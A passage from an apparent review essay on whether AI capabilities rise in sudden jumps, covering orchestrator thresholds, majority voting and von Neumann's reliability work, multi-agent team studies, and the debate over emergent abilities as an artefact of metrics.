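Reasoning clearly made the orchestrator better, and turning it on is another setting that changes *r* in one step. But with reasoning on, the orchestrator gained almost nothing from larger sub-agents, compared with about five points with reasoning off. One possible reason is that reasoning cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, so less depended on the sub-agents. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner is what limits such systems. Their results support that conclusion, but they do not show that improvements in sub-agents go unused until the planner improves.

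Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, tested seven orchestrators with two sets of models to call. The stronger set included GPT-5, and the weaker set relied on Claude Opus 4.1 and other models. All the orchestrators could also search the web and run code. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, were:

| Orchestrator | Weaker set | Stronger set | Gain |
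|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% | 30.6% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to orchestrate | 22.0% | 37.1% | 15.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 13.9% | 25.8% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | 19.7% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 32.8% | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.8% | 34.6% | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4% | 21.2% | 4.8 |

The trained orchestrator did best with each set but did not gain the most from the stronger one. The untrained version of the same model gained more, even though the trained version had practised with models from the stronger set. GPT-5 gained the least. It had scored 35.1% with only web search and code, so letting it call other models lowered its score. Su and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to pass work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. The assumption that an orchestrator picks the better method fails again here, for the model that scored highest when working alone.

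The untrained Qwen3-8B instead relied heavily on GPT-5, which takes little skill. If an orchestrator passes on the whole question in one call, *k* is 1 and the threshold is *a*/*s*. Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with only web search and code, and GPT-5 scored 23.4% with no tools, so the small model would have needed to handle only about one call in five correctly to benefit. A stored-up gain is likely to last only where passing on the whole task does not work, for instance because the work needs many separate requests or the orchestrator has to check the replies.

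### How far training can move the threshold

Training a small orchestrator can raise *r* without replacing it with a larger model. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost, speed and adherence to users' tool preferences. Its score with the stronger set of tools rose from 30.6% to 37.1%, slightly above the 35.1% that GPT-5 achieved with web search and code, at about a third of GPT-5's cost per question. An orchestrator can therefore direct models much stronger than itself, and the threshold is not a fixed number of parameters.

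*AOrchestra* reports a similar result on GAIA. The sub-agents always ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and the orchestrator could only delegate or give a final answer. The system scored 57% with Qwen3-8B as orchestrator and 80% with Gemini-3-Flash. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini-3-Flash raised its score to 68%, about half the difference. Part of that gain may have come from making more attempts, since the fine-tuned model made 56% more and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

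Even the untrained orchestrator was past the threshold in this experiment. Gemini-3-Flash scored 49% working alone in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and it did better when the untrained orchestrator directed it.

A separate test in *AOrchestra* isolates the skill of wording a request. On 50 GAIA questions, with the same sub-agents and tools throughout, the system scored 86% when sub-agents received only their instructions and 84% when they also received everything the orchestrator had seen so far. It scored 96% when the orchestrator added only the relevant parts of what it had seen. The difference between 86% and 96% is only five questions, but it suggests that a better choice of what to pass on can improve a system without any change to its tools.

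Training also helps much smaller models. In *Tool-R0* (2026), models learn to call tools by generating their own practice tasks. After this training, a model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 30.6% on several tests of tool calling, compared with 24.9% for an untrained model with 1.5 billion. The 1.5-billion model reached 47.8% after the same training, more than an untrained model with 3 billion parameters. If a tool required the skill of the untrained 3-billion model, a model half that size could use it after this training.

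Training methods therefore add another way for a leap to happen. A laboratory that has neglected orchestration could train an existing model for it and release the result as an update, without building a new large model or changing the tools. The recorded gains vary in size, though. The trained orchestrators of Su and colleagues and of *AOrchestra* improved by 6.5 and 11.5 percentage points, useful gains but much smaller than the rise from 30% to 73% in the example.

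### Whether the studies could detect a threshold

Most of these studies compared too few sizes to tell a threshold from a steady slope:

| Study | What varied | Number of sizes | Largest step between neighbouring sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues | Model using the tools | 5 | 4.2-fold |
| Bellam | Model using the tools | 6 Qwen3, 3 Gemma | 2.8-fold (Qwen3) |
| Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, division | Model looking for a tool | 6, 6 and 4 in three families | 3-fold |
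| Santillana | Model using the tools | 2 | 6.2-fold |
| Żywot and colleagues | Orchestrator | 2 | 4-fold |
| Żywot and colleagues | Sub-agents | 3 | 4.7-fold |
| *AOrchestra* | Orchestrator | 2 | Different model families |
| *E³-Orch* | Orchestrator | 2 | 2.3-fold |

When the orchestrator in *E³-Orch* grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters, its GAIA score rose from 15.2% to 20.5% and its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 5.1% to 7.8%. Scores at only two sizes cannot show the shape of the curve between them, so these increases could be part of a gradual rise or come just after the curve steepens.

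Bellam's experiment had the best chance of finding a threshold because it tested six model sizes on 500 tasks with repeated runs. Its results are evidence against a threshold between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, at least for tools that help find code. A threshold could still exist below that range or for tools that are harder to use. The division experiment also tested six sizes in two of its model families, but recognition rose and fell as size increased, so no single size marked the start of tool use.

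Testing more model sizes would not settle the question by itself, because the formula uses *r*, and parameter count is only a rough substitute for it. Bellam's test with the inserted answers came closest to measuring *r*, for three Qwen3 models and two Gemma models. A direct test would measure how often an orchestrator handles a call correctly, raise that rate in small steps, and record the whole system's success at each step with both a weak and a strong tool.

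Such a test would need many tasks. In the example, success is 30% at *r* = 0.76 and 37% at *r* = 0.80. With the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, the difference between two separate results like these would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so researchers could easily miss the start of the rise. They would need nearly 400 questions at each step for the difference to be twice its standard error, and several steps on either side of 0.76 to distinguish a bend from a smooth curve.

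## The case from voting, checking and shared search

In the *p*ⁿ model, raising end-to-end success from 10% to 90% requires halving the error rate about 4.5 times. Repeated voting can reduce this to a small fraction of one halving, because each round makes errors more common when component accuracy is below a critical point and rarer when it is above that point.

### Majorities of majorities

Suppose three copies of a model answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three copies are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The sum of the two is

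*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 0.52, the majority is right 53% of the time, which hardly justifies paying for three answers. But a system can also take a majority of majorities. Nine copies in three groups produce three group answers, each right 53% of the time, and the majority of those is right 54.5% of the time. Each further layer applies *f* again and triples the number of copies:

| Layers of voting | Answers needed | Accuracy if *p* = 0.52 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.48 |
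|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Applying *f* leaves *p* unchanged only at 0, ½ and 1. The slope of *f* near ½ is about 1.5, so each layer multiplies the distance from ½ by about 1.5, and accuracy moves towards 0 or 1. By contrast, requiring two steps to succeed turns *p* into *p*², which leaves only 0 and 1 unchanged and lowers everything in between. The dividing line is then at *p* = 1, which no component can exceed.

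With ten layers, the system goes from 10% to 90% accuracy as *p* goes from 49.1% to 50.9%. With twenty layers, the same rise takes an increase in *p* of only 0.03 percentage points. The rise is just as striking when measured by errors, because with ten layers the error rate of a single answer has to fall only from 50.9% to 49.1%, about a twentieth of a halving. The invented laboratory would go from 10% to 90% accuracy in 19 days, compared with four and a half years under multiplication.

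This steepness requires many answers, about 3.5 billion for twenty layers. Layering is also inefficient, since a single majority vote among about 5,000 copies is as accurate as the ten-layer system with 59,049. If *p* is below ½, voting lowers accuracy, and a model that is wrong slightly more often than right becomes a system that is almost always wrong.

### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The idea comes from early work on computers. In 1951 the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Keith Brueckner were trying to design a reliable computer from unreliable parts. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gell-Mann recalled that they connected majority-voting units in a random pattern and assumed that each unit worked correctly with a probability of "50% plus epsilon". John von Neumann, who visited the project as a consultant, addressed the same problem in von Neumann (1952), *Probabilistic Logics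 and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a series of lectures published in 1956. He thanked both physicists and treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident.

His machines included a "majority organ", a device that outputs the majority of its three inputs but can itself fail. Suppose it gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε. Accuracy after one layer is then

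ε + (1 − 2ε) × *f*(*p*),

and the slope at ½ falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). If ε is greater than 1/6, the slope is below 1, so every layer brings accuracy closer to 50%, however good the original inputs were. If ε is smaller, repeated voting brings any accuracy above ½ to a fixed ceiling. The ceiling is 99% when the device fails 1% of the time, 85% when it fails 10% of the time, and 69% when it fails 15% of the time.

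The system therefore behaves differently at the two thresholds. As the accuracy of the inputs passes ½, a system with many layers switches from one extreme to the other. As the reliability of the voting device passes 5/6, the ceiling rises continuously from 50%, though very steeply at first. Reducing the device's failure rate from 16.7% to 15% raises the ceiling by 19 percentage points.

Von Neumann also considered replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, and counting the bundle's signal as a 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1. Such a machine needs "restoring organs" to bring a bundle with a few wrong wires back towards agreement. These methods all required fairly good components. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his results, because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

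### A tree of language models

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, apply the same mathematics to AI agents. In their model, many agents answer a yes-or-no question and send their answers to other agents, which take majorities and pass the results up a tree. They measure accuracy by its lead over chance, 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. One layer of the tree multiplies a small lead by

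α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*).

Here γ is the fidelity of communication. It is 1 if every message arrives intact and 0.6 if the receiver gets one answer in five reversed. The correlation ρ is the probability that all the agents in a group give the same answer. Otherwise their errors are independent. The gain *g* depends on the fan-in, the number of answers that each vote combines. It is 1.5 for three answers (as in the example above), 1.875 for five and 2.19 for seven.

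If α is 1 or less, the lead shrinks layer by layer and a deep tree ends up guessing. If α is greater than 1, any positive lead grows until it reaches a ceiling, which is below 100% unless communication is perfect. For groups of five with a fidelity of 0.6, the critical correlation is 0.24, and the formulas give these ceilings:

| Correlation ρ | α | Accuracy of a very deep tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 85% |
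| 0.1 | 1.07 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 65% |
| 0.24 or more | 1 or less | 50% |

Liu and colleagues simulated trees with this fan-in and fidelity, starting from agents that were right 52.5% of the time. The results closely matched the formula, and the change near the critical correlation was sharper with 30 layers than with 10. The simulated agents followed the model's assumptions, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't test whether language models behave this way.

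Correlation limits the gain even when a single agent reads every answer. Adding agents does not help when they all make the same mistake, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − ρ(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 88% for any number of agents. Correlation also limits the gain when agents estimate a number and the system averages their estimates. Averaging can remove the independent part of the squared error, but a fraction ρ of the total remains. If ρ is 0.2, averaging the estimates of a hundred agents leaves 21% of the squared error of one agent, and averaging those of a million leaves 20%.

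The tree model understates the effect of shared mistakes because it draws them afresh at every vote. With perfect communication, a deep enough tree would therefore approach 100% accuracy even if ρ were 0.9. But copies of one language model may share a false belief about the question. Every group in the tree would then tend to make the same mistake, and no layer could correct it.

In this model, a single agent that can read all the answers can do at least as well as a tree, because a tree loses information on the way up. Trees become useful when the answers no longer fit into one agent's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A chain, in which each agent only passes on the previous agent's answer, has no critical point. If each handover keeps 90% of the lead over chance, ten handovers keep 35%, just as in the *p*ⁿ model.

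Even above the critical point, a tree may be a poor use of computation. Liu and colleagues prove that, while the lead is small, it grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so quadrupling the agents at most doubles it. A large amount of computation is better used on a single agent if quadrupling that agent's computation would more than double its lead.

### A million steps without an error

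*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to overcome the way success rates multiply across steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved it with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number increased. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

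Meyerson and colleagues used separate language model calls for each move, giving the model only the information it needed for that move. The system kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any response with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have made a mistake in its reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error, using a relatively small model with no special training for reasoning.

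In the worst case there is only one competing wrong answer. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the vote then chooses correctly with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

As long as *p* is above 0.5, a large enough *k* makes this as close to 1 as one likes. If there are several wrong answers, *p* can be lower, provided that the right answer is more likely than any one of the others. For a 95% chance of completing the million moves, the worst-case formula gives:

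| Accuracy of one answer | Lead required (*k*) | Average number of answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 50 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At 90% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of 11 instead of 8.

Voting also makes end-to-end success rise much more steeply. Without it, raising success on the million moves from 10% to 90% requires cutting errors from 2.2 per million answers to 0.1. When the winning answer must lead by 8 votes, the error rate of a single answer only has to fall from 16.4% to 11.8%, which the invented laboratory would achieve in about six months. Adding voting to a system that lacked it can also produce a leap, even if the model itself does not improve.

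The result depends on the kind of task. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, and each move in the puzzle has a single right answer, so the system can check exactly whether two answers match. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and chose it to test whether models can carry out long procedures reliably. The formula also assumes independent errors. If the model gets one position on the pegs wrong more often than not, usually by choosing the same wrong move, more votes make failure at that move more likely, and one such position among a million moves is enough to make the whole attempt fail.

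### Searching together

Critical points can also arise when agents share findings instead of voting. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents look for a hidden combination of facts. Each agent keeps a list of partial hypotheses, tests some of them, and passes the results to *d* other agents, which delete the hypotheses the results rule out. Each surviving hypothesis then branches into *b* more detailed ones.

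If each agent does one test per round, and one reported result eliminates a given wrong hypothesis with probability *q*, the number of wrong hypotheses changes each round by a factor of roughly

*r* = *b* × (1 − *q*)ᵈ.

Suppose that hypotheses split in two and *q* is 10%. With 6 communication partners per agent, *r* is 1.06 and the wrong hypotheses multiply, but with 7 it is 0.96 and they die out. The difference is small at first but compounds each round. After ten rounds, agents with 3 partners each would have 43 times as many wrong hypotheses as at the start, while agents with 12 would have 0.3% of the original number.

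Whether such a critical number exists depends on how many hypotheses one result bears on. Ruling out one password gives no information about the others, so there is no branching for communication to control. In a search for a faulty machine part, ruling out one part eliminates only the hypotheses about its subparts, and deeper searches need more communication. The critical number falls with depth if hypotheses combine the same facts in different ways, because refuting one fact then eliminates every hypothesis that includes it.

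Zheng and colleagues tested this last kind of search with 40 agents on three tasks: an artificial puzzle, finding the settings that trigger a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software, and finding which forces act in a simulated physical system. Agents that followed fixed rules agreed closely with the theory, although in the physics task the measured critical number was 17% too high on average. The results for four language models were mixed:

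| Task | Critical number in theory | Language models, automatic sharing | Language models, free to choose what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzle | 6.1 | 6.4 to 6.9 | 7.1 to 16.0 |
| Software fault | 10.9 | 10.1 to 12.9 | 12.9 to 29.2 |
| Physical forces | 6.1 | 8.2 to 11.0 | 8.5 to 17.1 |

In the last column, the prompt included an instruction to work for the success of the team. Even so, the models often did not report their results. Qwen3.5-9B, which had the highest critical numbers in that column, reported only 36% of its negative findings (those that would have eliminated wrong hypotheses). OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reported 84%, and its critical number in the software task was 13.7, compared with 29.2 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each agent had 20 partners, replacing Qwen3.5-9B with GPT-6 Luna would therefore take the team across the critical point. The argument for jumps predicts this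 sort of change, in which a better component alters the behaviour of the whole.

However, better components do not always move the team in that direction. When GPT-6 Luna reasoned for longer, its critical number usually stayed the same or rose, because more of the agents chose the same promising tests. In the software task, the average number of different facts they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, though individual agents were still at least as likely to complete the search.

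Success also changed gradually in the experiments. In the artificial puzzle, the chance that some agent found the answer rose smoothly with the number of partners. The rise was spread over a wide range of partner counts when the hidden combination had three parts, and over a much narrower range when it had up to eight. A true critical point would require an endless search. The estimates for language models are also rough, since Zheng and colleagues tested only five partner counts between 0 and 39 and interpolated between them.

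### Teams of agents in practice

If ordinary teams of agents were near such critical points, we would expect some to do far better than a single agent with the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets throughout. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

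Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by anywhere from a relative gain of 80.8% to a relative loss of 70.0% across 260 configurations. At these extremes, a single agent's score of 30% would become 54% or 9%. The largest gain came in financial analysis, where an orchestrator could divide up the work, and the largest loss came in a planning task whose steps depended on one another. Checking also limited errors, which grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately and unchecked, compared with 4.4 in teams with a central orchestrator.

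Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That figure is an average over many tasks, whereas *p* in the voting model is the chance of a right answer to one question, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the model's prediction that groups of accurate agents gain and groups of inaccurate ones lose. An agent that averages 45% might almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others. The teams also had to use part of a fixed budget for communication, which the simple voting model leaves out. The study's regression explained 37% of the variation in scores on data held out from fitting, so it misses much of what determines a team's success.

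*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the results of nine studies with 516 configurations of multi-agent systems, including part of the data from Kim and colleagues. Many studies had compared a team with one answer from a single model, so some of the team's advantage could come from generating more answers. *PACE* therefore also compares teams with a single model that answers several times and takes a majority vote, or that has the same budget as the team on some measure.

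Of the 318 comparisons that had both a single answer and repeated sampling as baselines, the team beat the single answer in 123. In 53 of those 123, the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling, though only 15 of the 53 advantages had been large enough to distinguish from random noise. The team did worse against repeated sampling than against a single answer in 279 of the 318. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below the sampled or budget-matched baselines and beat them in only 26% of comparisons. The gap was 1.2 points where a study enforced a common limit on computation.

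These results are evidence against the value of communication but little evidence against voting, because the baseline that beat the teams was often itself a vote. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote of five runs 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The sample also limits the conclusion, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one supplied 180 of the configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not treat the averages as estimates for the whole literature.

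His own experiment suggests how debate can undo the benefit of voting. Five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7%, slightly below the 58.1% for voting at a similar cost, a difference well within the margin of error. But the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debating had made their errors more correlated, which lowers α in the tree model.

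*PACE* contains a simple model of debate in which a team can help weak agents and hurt strong ones without any critical point. Suppose in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability 0.18, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability 0.22. Accuracy then moves towards 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.22), or 45%, from either side. Agents that start at 30% rise to 36% after one round, and agents that start at 70% fall to 60%. This process shrinks differences in accuracy, whereas repeated voting amplifies small differences around 50%.

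A checker that accepts 90% of corrections but only 10% of changes from right to wrong raises the level where accuracy settles from 45% to 88%. As the checker gradually improves, this level also rises gradually. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the ratio between the probability of correcting a wrong answer and the probability of changing a right answer to a wrong one to match the reported 45%, so the model illustrates how such a figure could arise but is not evidence that it arose this way.

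He gives three reasons why a capability threshold of this kind is hard to establish. First, scores cannot exceed 100%, so an agent at 90% can gain at most 10 points while an agent at 30% can gain 70. Gains will therefore shrink near the top even if coordination works equally well. Second, the single agent's score varies with the benchmark and the model family, and either could explain a difference. Third, the comparison needs a suitable baseline. If a single agent using no more computation than the team does as well, coordination has failed. A team's higher score shows that coordination helped, but only if the single agent had at least as much computation. When he fitted a regression that allowed the effect of teams to change abruptly at some level of single-agent accuracy, he found no break in the data from the nine studies.

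## The case that the jump lies in the metric

In the invented laboratory, the component's error rate halves every year, and only the all-or-nothing score on the 100-step task rises steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities reported in language models arise in the same way. In their view, the models had improved steadily, and researchers saw jumps because they had chosen metrics that turn steady improvement into a steep curve and had asked too few questions to detect the start of the rise.

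Both sides accept the shape of the all-or-nothing curve but disagree about whether it or the smoother curve underlying it describes what a model can do.

### How a metric bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the observation that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. As an illustration, they suppose that a model with *N* parameters has an average loss per token of (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is positive and α is negative. The probability that it gets a token right is then

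*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1.

Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model's average score is *p*⁵, assuming errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, and use this as an approximation. Another metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It averages about 5 × (1 − *p*), which is linear in *p*.

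| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers | Chance of no perfect answer in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 36% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | almost nil |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | almost nil |

The last column shows why the size of the test matters. At 20% accuracy per token, a model needs about 3,000 questions to produce one perfect answer on average. A researcher with 100 questions will almost certainly record a zero and may conclude that the model cannot add. Even after accuracy per token doubles, the chance of another zero is more than one in three. Testing only a few large models makes the improvement look even more abrupt, because the rise then happens between two data points.

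Multiple-choice scoring usually involves a cutoff instead of a product. The model scores 1 if it gives the correct option its highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, moving the correct option from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24 in its simplest form, where lower is better.

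### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, which Wei and colleagues had presented as an emergent ability. They had four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of perfect answers rose sharply with model size, but scores based on edit distance improved smoothly for the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues then generated more questions and found that every model, including the smallest, gave perfect answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

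This is their best evidence, because only the scoring changed. But it comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence for any combination of task and model family. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that a researcher had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, the multiple-choice score and an exact match with the correct text. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under the multiple-choice score, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score instead.

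The 92% figure is less decisive than it sounds, since it also depends on how many tasks use those two metrics. The LaMDA comparison avoids this problem by applying two metrics to the same tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few apparent jumps would occur by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which a researcher might notice one.

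In the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the curve rose abruptly. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence that metrics created the jumps in language models.

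Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between the preprint and the published paper. In May 2023, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they call it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allow that other abilities may really appear abruptly.

### From tokens to steps

The argument also applies to combined systems if we treat steps like tokens. End-to-end success corresponds to a perfect answer, and the number of wrong steps in a run corresponds to the edit distance.

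Small tests are an even greater problem here because running an agent is expensive. Suppose an evaluator gives the invented laboratory's system 228 different tasks of 100 steps each. In year 1, the system gets 90% of steps right and will almost certainly fail every task. In year 2, it gets 95% right and still has a 26% chance of failing them all. An evaluator who checked every step would have 22,800 results. They could measure the year 1 error rate of 10% to within about 0.4 percentage points, and would easily notice it halving by year 2.

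However, steps are harder to score than digits. A sum has one correct digit in each position, but an agent can often reach the same result by several routes, so somebody has to judge whether each step was sound. Counting wrong steps also treats them as equally bad. In the Oslo example, fetching the wrong weather station's record is a single wrong step, but it makes the answer worthless.

The critique also does little to weaken the other arguments for jumps. Below the threshold for using a tool, improving the tool does not change the orchestrator's answers, so rescoring them cannot reveal an improvement. A majority vote is a cutoff much like the multiple-choice score, but it is part of the system, not the test. When the accuracy of single answers passes 50%, a system with many layers of voting goes from mostly wrong to mostly right. A score that gave credit for correct votes that lost would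 measure the individual copies rather than the final answer, which is all the user receives.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that remained under a continuous metric, which should not happen if jumps come only from the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them at regular intervals on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, the three models followed the same curve, so a small model with long training scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss.

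Scores rose from the start on eight of the sets. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. When guessing among four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75, so the early improvement could come from guessing with less confidence. Some of the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA might have the same explanation.

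The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, because losses on different texts are not comparable. Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematical problems. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps, like the curve for an orchestrator whose tool has just become worth using.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 language models with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the probability of the correct option. The jump on a set of questions in Persian became a smooth rise, but the jumps on MMLU and multiple-choice arithmetic remained.

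Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty, based on how well the models below the jump had done on them. Before the jump, larger models did worse on the hardest questions, while performance on the easiest ones rose and then fell. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both turned upwards. One hard question asked which way heat doesn't flow. The smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the option that would have been right without the word "doesn't". They suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question and only later take account of the negation. If so, a flat average can hide considerable change, even with a continuous metric.

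Some of the original critics later found another limit to their remedy. In *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice score for five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On one set of science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, but marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation again.

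Rescaling makes scores harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. A larger model may give the correct option more probability than before but give a tempting wrong option even more, and nobody had a good rule for predicting how the wrong option's probability would change. A continuous metric can therefore remove the steepness of a curve and still leave forecasters surprised. Even so, researchers have continued to use likelihood-based metrics for forecasting, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes.

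### Training runs that split into two groups

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, so researchers can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

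As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, except that successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, when models reached three layers or two attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use). This happened well before most runs succeeded. The split between failed and successful runs remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

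They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) in 80 different ways, then trained each version further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. When the questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level with only 10%.

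This kind of failure matters for combined systems, which depend on components producing output in the right format. Santillana's larger cybersecurity model may be another example. It did far worse at tool calls in one training run than in the other three, though four runs are too few to tell.

A laboratory usually trains only one very large model per generation. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some skill is 20% in one generation, 50% in the next and 80% in the one after. The public may see a model without the skill followed by a model with it, at a date that depends partly on luck. The jump between the models is real, although the probability rose steadily. A forecaster who knew that probability could only give odds on when the skill would appear. Nobody knows how often this happens in the largest models, because training hundreds of them to find out would cost too much.

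Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within single training runs. They used saved versions of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied with the seed. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

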